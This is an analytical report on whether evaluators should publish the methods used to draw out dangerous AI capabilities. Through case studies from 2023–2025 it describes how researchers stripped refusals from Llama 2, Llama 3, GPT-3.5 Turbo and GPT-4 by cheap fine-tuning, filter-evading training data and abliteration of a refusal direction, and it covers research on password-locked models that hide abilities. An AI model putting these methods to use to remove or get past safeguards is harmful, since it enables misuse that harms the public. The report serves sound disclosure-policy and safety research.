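# Publishing the methods used to draw out dangerous AI capabilities: what evaluators disclose and what attackers could gain

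## How evaluators draw out dangerous abilities, and what a published method can give away

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building a biological weapon. The models tested are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The companies that develop the models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent research groups all run these tests. Companies publish many of the results in documents called model reports or system cards.

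Evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities by asking it harmful questions and reading the answers, but they usually go further. They may remove the model's refusals, train it on more examples, give it tools, or spend weeks wording the questions. This work is called elicitation, and its aim is to bring out the most a model can do. A capable attacker would do much the same. An evaluator who describes the work in enough detail for others to repeat it has therefore published instructions that an attacker could follow, though people disagree about how much work a given set of instructions would save.

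### Why a model can look safer than it is

Before release, developers train a model to decline harmful requests, and many add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Suppose an evaluator asks the finished product a hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and gets ninety-five refusals. The refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests the model declines, is 95%. The evaluator can't tell from this rate whether the model could have answered the questions it refused.

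*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, defence and harm separately. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because a model may have learned hazardous facts but refuse to share them. Relying only on the refusal rate understates the risk, since a model that refuses most questions may still give usable help on the few it answers. The harm score covers only the questions the model answered.

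Safeguards can also mislead evaluators in less obvious ways. Some developers use "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget a dangerous subject. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that an evaluator might conclude the knowledge is gone when a determined adversary could still retrieve it. They want developers to test models both with and without safeguards. This isn't a perfect remedy, because removing safeguards can damage the model. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, for example, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without.

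Even when a model doesn't refuse a task, researchers may not yet have found the best way to use it. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. A test on release day can completely miss an ability like this. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model has but the research community hasn't noticed.

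### Four kinds of elicitation

Refusal removal changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, so that the model stops declining harmful requests. One way is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Another is to edit the weights directly.

Fine-tuning used to mean adjusting every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes much less because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on consists of pairs of thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the large matrix they modify. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix holds 100 million values, while a pair of thin matrices, 10,000 by 10 and 10 by 10,000, holds 200,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of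 the memory use of full fine-tuning, with results about as good or better on the models tested.

Evaluators also fine-tune models on material from a particular field, such as biology or computer security, to make them better at work in that field and not just more willing to do it.

Prompting changes the request without changing the model's weights. An evaluator may ask the model to plan or to break a task into parts, and may also collect several answers and keep the best. Prompts designed to get past refusals are called jailbreaks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, one crowdsourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful jailbreak attacks on leading models.

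A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent. It consists of the prompt, the tools, and the loop that runs them. The model proposes an action, such as a computer command, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model for the next step. In some scaffolds, several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many of these techniques by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from a review of published benchmark results, most of them on harmless tasks and all on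 models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how much more dangerous a current model becomes. They do help explain why evaluators use these techniques. Davidson and colleagues also concluded that a wide range of people can make such cheap improvements, which is a difficulty for regulators.

Elicitation can be hard to get right even when it takes few resources. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the work as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A published prompt that works on only one model loses its value when people move on to the next, but publishing the craft behind it, including what to try and what usually fails, would give newcomers knowledge they lack.

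### Unlocking an ability and adding one

Some methods draw out an ability the model already gained in training, while others add a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether further training mainly makes reachable behaviour more likely or expands what the model can reach. The paper uses "elicitation" only for the former, but evaluators tend to use it for both.

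The cleanest evidence on unlocking comes from models with abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose. The researchers train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without it. Because they know what the model can do, they can measure how much of the ability each technique recovers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on 512 high-quality examples was not much better than fine-tuning on four. On nearly every task, high-quality examples brought the model close to its full performance. When a weaker model wrote the examples, the locked model surpassed that model but stayed below its own full performance. An evaluator who trains on mediocre examples can therefore underestimate what a model can do.

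*The Elicitation Game* found that prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, could not. An ability that researchers have hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one nobody has seen the model use, so "four examples" shouldn't be read as a general rule.

You can't tell from the name of a training method whether it teaches a model new abilities or unlocks ones it already had. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may only amplify existing abilities when tightly constrained, though it sounds more like discovery. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions meant to let researchers distinguish teaching from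 unlocking by measurement, which suggests that the question is still unsettled.

The distinction matters for publication because it affects which details would help an attacker. If a handful of ordinary examples is enough to stop a model refusing, an attacker could put together similar ones in an afternoon, so withholding them offers little protection. But if a team has paid specialists to write training material that the model could not have produced, much of the new ability comes from that material. A paper could then describe its training procedure in full and give away little, as long as it withheld the data.

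### The 2023 warning

Researchers worried about publishing dangerous methods before language models became the main concern. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) argued that no single rule would fit all of machine learning, and called for processes to decide when and how to release different types of research output. Shevlane and 20 co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few research organisations, raised the same concern about evaluations themselves. Most of their paper argues for more testing, but a section near the end lists ways the testing could backfire, including through four kinds of potentially hazardous information.

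Results come first on their list. Proof that a model can do something dangerous could prompt a government or a criminal group to invest in doing it. The authors repeat an old remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. Evaluation datasets are hazardous because a set of questions and answers that tests for a dangerous skill can also train a model in it. (Publishing the questions has a second cost, which has nothing to do with attackers: they may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.)

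The paper counts prompts and fine-tuning as elicitation techniques, including inventive ways of setting the task and the choice of training data. A bad actor could use these techniques on similar models. The remaining category is trained models, where the paper distinguishes between following off-the-shelf methods and creating a dangerous capability in a way that would itself be a research contribution. It compares the research case to gain-of-function work in virology, where scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

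They say evaluators should be especially careful about sharing a technique if producing it took "creativity, expert knowledge, or time-consuming experimentation". Presumably this is because publishing a technique saves readers roughly the work of inventing it. This test is consistent with the claim that many methods are so generic that others will soon rediscover them.

It's a sensible test, but it measures how hard a method is to invent and leaves out how hard it is to use. A technique may be obvious to any specialist and still be too hard for everyone else to use until someone turns it into a simple program, which can require no creativity.

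### Six levels of disclosure

"Publishing the method" can mean very different things, then. The table sets out six levels, with what each leaves for an imitator to do.

| Level | What a reader gets | What an imitator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | The model did, or did not, show the ability after elicitation | A method, and everything below |
| General idea and its cost | The type of method, and roughly how much time or money it took | Data, a working design and a good deal of trial and error |
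| Data | The training examples, or the text of the prompts | The settings and software to use them |
| Exact settings | The detailed choices that made the method work | Software, and any data not published |
| Code | Programs that carry out the method | A model, suitable hardware and any missing data |
| Altered model | The finished product | A way to run it |

The levels don't always build on one another, since a team can release its code but keep its data, or publish every setting of a method without sharing the program. Different levels also help different people. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential misusers into ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks; skilled developers, who can run public fine-tuning tools on a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable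 to a model's own developers. A professional team may need only the general idea of a method, while an ordinary user can do nothing with the idea but a great deal with an altered model. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable group can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for everyone else.

Two documents from 2025 show how much people in the field disagree about how much detail to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) reflects discussions among the large AI developers that belong to the Forum. Under its tiers, evaluators should publish high-level findings and methods, share details of fine-tuning and scaffolding only within trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses and training data private. A footnote records that many experts wanted the fine-tuning and scaffolding details made public, but there was not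 enough agreement. The Forum's compromise was that evaluators might publish the hours of effort and the broad principle, such as the use of tools, which in the table's terms means stopping at the general idea and its cost.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for much more. For full marks under their standard, a report must describe the fine-tuning data, how the team designed its prompts, with examples if possible, and the limits and settings it used. They argue that outsiders can't judge a claim that a model is safe without knowing how hard anyone tried to make it dangerous, and that they learn almost nothing from the words "custom fine-tuning". Evaluators may leave a detail out of the public report if it is too sensitive, as long as an independent third party sees it and vouches for the work. Their standard seems the better default, at least for a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability,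 because that is when readers most need to know how hard evaluators tried to draw it out. Some of the experts the Forum consulted made much the same point. Practice falls well short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with it and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the weaker items in every one.

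### Hosted models and released weights

The consequences of a disclosure depend on who holds the model's weights. The company behind a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights.

If a researcher publishes a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the company can add a filter, retrain the model or close the accounts of people who use the method, and a fix reaches every user at once. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues note that this can also override the safeguards, but the company can still change the fine-tuning service or shut it down.

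The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. Websites that distribute models can take one down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier for casual misusers. But a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere, and nobody can erase the copies already on people's machines. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep using the old one.

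This undermines the common rule of keeping a security flaw quiet until it is fixed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set time such as twelve months. But a patch never reaches copies of the weights already in circulation, so after twelve months the method works on them as well as it did on the first day. Secrecy can still delay attackers, and it may keep the method from less skilled people for longer.

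A disclosure can change an open-weight model only before its release. Tse and colleagues, in a framework Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, give the example of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then it became available through an API, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. A partner who found a way to strip the safeguards during those tests could have shared the full method with the developer in private, while there was still time to change the model or hold it back.

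## Removing Llama 2's refusals in 2023: one group withheld its method while others published

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models. Meta had trained the chat versions, Llama 2-Chat, to refuse harmful requests. More than 350 people helped with the first stage of this safety training, and testers spent months attacking the models to find weaknesses. That October and November, four teams showed that a modest amount of fine-tuning could undo this kind of training in Llama 2-Chat and other models. The teams used similar methods but made different decisions about what to publish.

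### One GPU and less than $200

Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith, Pranav Gade and Jeffrey Ladish were the team that withheld the most. Ladish, of Palisade Research, mentored the project, which began in a summer training programme for AI safety researchers. The team called their altered models BadLlama and made versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) described the versions they made with LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They also stored the original weights at reduced numerical precision so that even the largest model fitted on a single GPU, the kind of processor that trains and runs most AI models. Each model cost less than $200, including GPU rental, and one engineer did most of the work.

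To measure refusals, the researchers started with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. They found it repetitive, with little on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, so they wrote their own set, RefusalBench, which has 783 requests in seven categories, including hacking, weapons and misinformation. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 618 of these, or 78.9%. The altered model refused three of them, and five of the 520 in AdvBench.

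A simple program counted these refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, so it could miss a refusal in unusual words. A person read all 783 of the altered model's answers and found four refusals, one more than the program had counted. That check covered only the altered model, so the original's count of 618 may be too low. In a companion study, people judged the answers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and found that it refused almost everything.

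The altered model was otherwise about as capable as before. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The team thought Llama 2-Chat probably already had the ability to produce harmful answers, and that LoRA had only drawn it out.

The companion study, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), covered the 13-billion-parameter model. Gade and colleagues fine-tuned it for less than $200, without LoRA or any similar shortcut. They estimated that Meta had used about $553,000 worth of computing to train the same model originally. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The fine-tuned model followed 99.5% of the harmful instructions in most categories and about 90% of the requests for hate speech.

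Because a model can agree to a request and still give a useless answer, the team had a person rate each answer as unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful. These ratings are more informative than a refusal rate, but the rater wasn't testing whether the instructions would work, and a fluent answer about a pathogen can impress a reader who has never worked in a laboratory.

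### Concept, cost and results

Lermen and colleagues saw two ways their work could cause harm. Someone could get hold of the altered model, or reproduce the work and misuse the result.

To guard against theft, the group kept the weights to itself and followed standard security practice. It also argued that a leak would add little to what people could already download. Other developers had released versions of Llama 2 that would help with almost anything. Most of these developers hadn't needed to remove any refusals, because Meta had published the base models as well as the chat models, and they had trained a base model to follow instructions using examples that contained no refusals.

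The team withheld the dataset and exact methods to make copying harder. They thought the basic concept, the cost and the results were "enough to make the point convincingly", though they admitted they might inspire others to try.

Their reasoning makes sense given whom they wanted to persuade. In the forum post that announced the work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), they asked Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models, summarizing their message as "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". An executive deciding whether to release a model has to believe that removing its refusals is cheap, but doesn't need to be able to do it. In a reply on the forum, Gade said he had been fairly sure from the start that the attack would work to some degree, but hadn't known what resources it would take. He saw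 the answer as a baseline for decision-makers.

Of the six levels of disclosure, the team went slightly beyond the second, which covers the general idea and its cost, by naming LoRA. They made RefusalBench available on request and printed seven of its prompts in an appendix.

The team was less careful elsewhere. Their paper printed some of the altered model's harmful answers, behind a content warning. *unRLHF*, a further post by Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023), put the cost of the 13-billion-parameter model at about $160 and described an earlier approach that had given poor results. It also showed, word for word, some prompting tricks that drew dangerous answers from Falcon-180B, another open-weight model. These tricks were simple and probably familiar to anyone who followed jailbreaks, but they gave readers a method that worked immediately and needed no training.

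### What the other three teams published

When the two forum posts appeared on 12 October 2023, a fuller account of how to do much the same thing was already public. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had released it on 4 October in *Shadow Alignment*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations, including the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat, on 100 harmful examples. This took one GPU-hour (one GPU running for an hour).

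They tested the altered Llama models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malicious software, three subjects they had kept out of the training examples. According to Gade and colleagues, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 98.5% of these questions and the larger model to 99.5%. Although the training examples were all single exchanges in English, the effect carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese.

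Yang and colleagues wanted to raise the alarm and protect open-weight models from attackers. They explained step by step how they had produced their examples, printed an instruction they had used to generate questions, and gave their training settings. A competent developer could follow this nearly complete recipe without inventing anything, and would have to produce only 100 examples.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) followed on 5 October with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied the smallest Llama 2-Chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune by uploading examples. They wrote 330 test requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers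 with the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 examples.

OpenAI screened the data customers uploaded, but as far as the team could tell, it caught none of their 100 harmful examples. The team then wrote ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. None of the moderation systems they tried flagged these conversations, and the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst score reached 87.3%.

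Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the models' safeguards. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular public collection of ordinary instructions, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The same collection raised Llama 2-Chat's share from 0.3% to 16.1%. The effect was much smaller than with harmful examples, but a company could still weaken its chatbot's safeguards by accident.

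Qi and colleagues explained in detail what they chose to release. They withheld their 330 test requests and the models' answers because publishing them could make harmful uses easier to find. Some answers, for example, contained what might be real links to malicious websites. They added results on a public set of less practical requests so that others could check the work. They released their code but not all the data needed for the attacks, and argued that the code made little difference because ordinary fine-tuning already did noticeable damage.

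The argument about code is reasonable, but the choice of data to publish is odd. An appendix contains all ten obedience conversations, which Qi's team invented and no filter caught. The explicitly harmful examples came from a public dataset and required no ingenuity. Under Shevlane and colleagues' test, evaluators should take most care with techniques that needed creativity or expert knowledge, so the obedience conversations were the ones to withhold. Qi's team did tell OpenAI about the results before publication, which gave the company a chance to protect its service but did nothing for Llama 2-Chat.

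In November 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues extended the attack to GPT-4, then the strongest hosted model, in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model to refuse.) Working with OpenAI as outside testers, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples. The share of harmful answers to 59 prohibited requests rose from 6.8% to 94.9%, while scores on standard tests fell only slightly or improved.

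They put the cost at under $245, most of it for writing the requests. Three undergraduates had written 78 of them in about an hour. The rest came from a public set, but the team included what writing them would have cost. GPT-4 fine-tuning had no public price yet, so the team guessed that part of the estimate, about $63, from OpenAI's other prices.

The answers in the training set came from a refusal-free version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters that someone had already released. An altered open-weight model was thus used to attack a more capable hosted one. A team deciding whether to release such a model has to consider this use as well as the value of the model's own answers, but Lermen and colleagues did not mention it among their reasons for withholding theirs.

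Zhan and colleagues described each step of their method and gave the wording of a short conversation that overcame the altered model's remaining refusals. They had reported the findings to OpenAI, which began to filter some harmful training requests, but when the team ran the method again, their own examples still passed the filter.

| Work | Date | Models | Scale and cost | What readers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
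| Yang and colleagues | 4 October 2023 | Eight open-weight models | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | Steps for producing the data, part of the prompt text, training settings |
| Qi and colleagues | 5 October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat (7 billion) | Ten examples, under $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Code, settings and one complete training set, but not the test requests or raw answers |
| Lermen and colleagues | Post 12 October, paper 31 October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, three sizes | Under $200 per model | Name of the technique, cost, results and sample answers, but not the weights, data or exact method |
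| Zhan and colleagues | November 2023 | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 340 examples, under $245 | Steps for producing the data, itemised costs, text of a follow-up conversation |

Qi's team published much of its method but withheld the harmful answers, whereas Lermen's team published harmful answers and kept its method private. The method is more useful to someone who wants to alter a model. A few sample answers may upset readers, but most of them would not help an attacker.

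### The dispute on LessWrong

Lermen's team posted its work on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and an argument started in the comments. One commenter had found the same thing in their own projects but had decided not to post about it, because they thought it "inappropriate to highlight a safety concern without offering a corresponding safety solution". They had strongly downvoted both of the team's posts for describing the mechanics at length. Another commenter, who was also fine-tuning Llama, said their team planned to take its results privately to politicians.

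One of the authors replied that they had asked many people whether publication would increase the danger. They believed the first step was to show clearly that safety training didn't survive LoRA, and they didn't know whether training that did survive it was possible. The author suggested starting with three ideas from Yang and colleagues: filtering harmful text from the original training data, training models to resist this kind of attack, and building models that break down when someone tries to retrain them for harm. The only working example the author knew of involved a small model of a different type. The objector wasn't persuaded, but noted that the votes seemed to favour publication and stopped arguing.

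The objection amounts to keeping a flaw quiet until it is fixed, which does little for open weights already in circulation. If everyone had done that, Meta and other developers would have had no public warning of a problem they could still avoid in their next release. A private warning would not have reached the policymakers and the public, whom the authors also hoped to influence. The commenter's case against the amount of detail was stronger, because readers could follow an argument about Llama 2 without working tricks for Falcon-180B.

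Other readers doubted that the altered models were very dangerous. One argued that they could only repeat what was already on the internet, where a search would find it more easily. Another asked whether criminals would bother with fine-tuning when they could give an ordinary chatbot an innocent-sounding reason for the same request. The author answered that it would be hard to find a pretext for asking about anthrax, and that future models might detect pretexts. Neither side had much evidence on how useful the answers were. I think the doubters were probably closer to the truth about the models of 2023, but their argument gets weaker as models improve.

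Another reader asked whether the team would release the harmful questions in RefusalBench. The reader accepted the reasons for keeping the technique private, but pointed out that the team had criticised the public alternative to RefusalBench and that other researchers could use the better test. The post already offered the questions on request. That is sensible for a list that helps people measure refusals and does very little to help remove them, though someone has to keep answering requests for access.

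In January 2024 Qi's team presented its results to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The newsletter Interconnects, in *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, concluded from the recent papers that most arguments for demanding "safety" in open-weight releases were nearly dead, and that developers should still release the parameters. If safety training can be removed this easily, its presence is little evidence that a release is safe. Lermen's team instead took the ease of removal as a reason to keep the weights private.

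### From $200 to $2.50

Palisade Research continued the series after Meta released Llama 3. On 1 July 2024, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported removing the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, or took half an hour on a free cloud service. Newer methods cut the times to about 30 minutes for the larger model and one minute for the smaller one.

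The large model's rate of compliance with requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs rose from 7% to 96% on a standard set of harmful requests. This rate counts attempts to answer, and Volkov warned that a model could score well while writing gibberish. The altered models mostly scored close to the originals on short versions of six common tests, but they did worse in mathematics. After the standard form of fine-tuning, the large model's mathematics score fell from about 92% to 87%, and the small model's from 76% to 68%. The short tests are only approximations, so some of that drop may be noise.

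Volkov disclosed more than the team had in 2023. He named the software he had used and each technique, including a memory-saving form of LoRA that had become the industry standard. He kept the two training datasets private but said that one held about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs from the original BadLlama and the other about 5,000 better ones from later work. He added that whoever did the training could share the result as an add-on of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone could attach to their own copy of Llama 3.

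The reported price of removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model fell from under $200 to under $2.50 in about eight months. It's hard to say how much of that fall came from better methods, because both figures are upper limits and they apply to different models. For small models, the price had never been very high. In October 2023, Yang and colleagues needed only one GPU-hour, which would have cost about $1.50 at the rate that Gade and colleagues used. The BadLlama team trained on far more examples than Yang's team or Qi's, which must account for some of its higher cost.

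Volkov's longer history also needs careful reading. He wrote that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and credited better algorithms. But the first figure is an extrapolation from a project that taught a small model to follow instructions, scaled up to a model about nine times the size, rather than a measurement of refusal removal. The comparison is also between models of similar ability, not similar size. By 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match an older one with 65 billion on MMLU, so an attacker had much less to train. The source of the saving doesn't matter to the attacker. Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025, although at $2.50 the price of computing had already stopped being an obstacle.

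### What the withholding delayed

The 2023 team withheld its fine-tuned weights, dataset and exact method. Anyone able to run a model could have used the weights, while the dataset and method would mainly have saved work for people able to fine-tune one.

Withholding BadLlama's weights can't have delayed the first refusal-free Llama 2, because Gade and colleagues list public versions in all three sizes, but it may have delayed a better one. They compared BadLlama with the highest-ranked public version of the same size. On the first try, the public model refused 13.3% of AdvBench requests and BadLlama refused 2.1%. When people could ask for up to three answers, the public model's rate also fell to 2.1%. The gap was wider on RefusalBench, where the public model followed 60% to 80% of the instructions, depending on the category, and gave less helpful answers on average. An ordinary user without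 access to BadLlama therefore got somewhat worse answers and had to retry some requests a few times.

Keeping the dataset and method private probably delayed skilled developers very little. Yang and colleagues had published a nearly complete recipe eight days before the BadLlama posts appeared, and Qi's team had shown that ten examples could remove many of a model's refusals. Yang's team had not tried models above 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware. Someone who wanted to alter the 70-billion-parameter version needed to know that LoRA would work on one GPU, which Lermen's team had published. That information may well have been more useful to such a person than the data Lermen's team withheld.

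A few people with modest skills may have given up because they had no dataset, but no one tracked attempts to copy the work. I suspect that withholding the method delayed capable attackers by days at most, and that withholding the weights did more good than withholding the rest. It also did little harm to research. Other researchers couldn't repeat the BadLlama experiments exactly, but they could check the main claim using Yang's and Qi's papers. Lermen's team could withhold its method with so little harm partly because other teams published theirs. Had all the teams withheld their methods, Meta could more easily have dismissed the results.

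The pattern continued with Llama 3. Palisade's datasets were still private, but Volkov noted that a high-quality version of the 70-billion-parameter model without refusals was public within 20 days. Whoever made it didn't need a dataset of harmful answers because they used abliteration, which edits the weights directly without fine-tuning.

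## The refusal-direction paper of 2024 and the automatic tool that followed

Abliteration came from researchers who were studying how language models work and whose main aim wasn't to break them. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their colleagues posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), on 27 April 2024, nine days after Meta released Llama 3. If Volkov's figure of 20 days is right, the refusal-free version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 appeared no more than eleven days after the preview. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), came out in June and later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In November 2025 a program that applied the idea automatically came into use, and the number of refusal-free models rose steeply.

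### One direction in thousands

A language model turns each piece of text in a request into a list of thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before choosing the next word. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern across the numbers, and some directions correspond to things a person would recognise, such as how positive a piece of text is.

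Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity that harmful and harmless requests produced in 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in this activity that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing the direction while a model was running made it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have declined, and adding the direction made it decline harmless ones. One model, for example, said it would be unethical to list five books about machine learning.

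Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by looking at what happens inside it, and they often struggle to show that an explanation is correct. Arditi's team had first tried to trace refusal through the individual parts of a model and got only a rough outline. The refusal direction gave them a much simpler claim, which they could test by changing the model. They also used it to explain an existing attack, in which people add odd-looking text to a request and that text suppresses the refusal direction.

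The team acknowledged that it didn't know how a model identifies requests it should refuse, or whether the direction represents refusal itself or something closely related, such as danger. It also didn't know whether future models would have such a direction.

Neel Nanda, one of the project's supervisors, told readers of the preview that this was interpretability work first and safety work second. The aim was to test whether understanding a model's internals could help with a real task. One reader objected that people could already remove refusals by other means, so the result gave little reason to trust the team's techniques. If abliteration was no better than fine-tuning, publishing it gave attackers little, but the result was also weaker evidence that interpretability is useful.

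### No harmful answers to train on

Erasing the direction while a model runs requires special software. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights once, so that the model can no longer represent the direction, has the same effect. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run. The computing cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

That price wasn't a breakthrough, since Volkov's fine-tuning of Llama 3, reported two weeks after the paper, cost less than $2.50 for a model of the same size. Abliteration was simpler than fine-tuning because it needed no training run or collection of harmful answers. It did need harmful requests, but researchers had published lists of them as tests for years.

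Lermen's team and Volkov had both kept their training datasets private. Whatever protection that gave now applied only to people who insisted on fine-tuning.

The edited models kept most of their abilities. Most scored close to the originals on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell. Refusals didn't disappear entirely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a sample of refusal-free models on 55 harmful requests. The 12 abliterated models answered 68% of them, compared with 13% for the models they came from. Another 12 models, made by training or fine-tuning, answered 78%, compared with 21% for theirs. The researchers counted answers by searching for refusal phrases, and the two groups started from different models, so the ten-point gap may not mean much. But these results don't suggest that abliteration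 was the stronger method.

### The case for publishing

Arditi's team published nearly everything. Their preview described the method step by step and linked to a demonstration that readers could run, which reaches the code level on the six-level scale of disclosure. The team had no private dataset to withhold.

In the preview, the team said it didn't think disclosure introduced any new risk, because others had already shown that fine-tuning could cheaply undo safety training, and the developer of every model in the study had also published a base model without that training. The team's position shifted slightly in the June paper, where it acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals but argued that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. The team hoped the work would inform decisions about whether to release more powerful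 models and encourage others to develop safety training that is harder to remove.

The point about fine-tuning was sound for anyone who could fine-tune a model. Yang and colleagues had already published their recipe, and a person able to follow it gained little from a method that didn't require collecting 100 examples.

The point about base models was weaker. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a user has to train it further before it works as an assistant, while an abliterated chat model is ready to use immediately. The point also doesn't apply if a developer releases only the chat version.

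By Shevlane and colleagues' test, this technique called for careful handling because producing it took both creativity and expert knowledge. The case for care was much clearer than with fine-tuning on harmful examples, which was an obvious thing to try. Yet Arditi's team would have found it hard to withhold the method, because their claim was about how models work, not about cost, as Lermen's team's was. To check it, other researchers had to find the direction and erase it themselves, and anyone who knows how to do that also knows how to remove refusals. The team could have left out the working demonstration, or described only the temporary change and not the permanent edit, but either omission would have delayed a specialist by perhaps a few days.

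So "marginally" was a fair description of the method's effect on specialists, but a less accurate forecast of its effect on everyone else once somebody made it easy to use.

### From a script to a single command

People had packaged abliteration into scripts well before the automatic tool appeared. By July 2025 Lin and colleagues had found 548 models made by abliteration. The descriptions of 180 of them identified the script used, and there were only six different scripts, all public. Most of the people who made these models presumably ran a program that someone else had written from the paper, rather than working from the paper themselves.

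Users of a script still had to choose where to intervene in a model and how strongly. The best settings vary from one model to another, and a poor choice leaves refusals in place or damages the model's other abilities. People found good settings by trial and error. According to the technology blog Kiledjian (2026), the automatic tool tries many combinations itself and looks for those that remove the most refusals while changing the model's answers to harmless requests the least.

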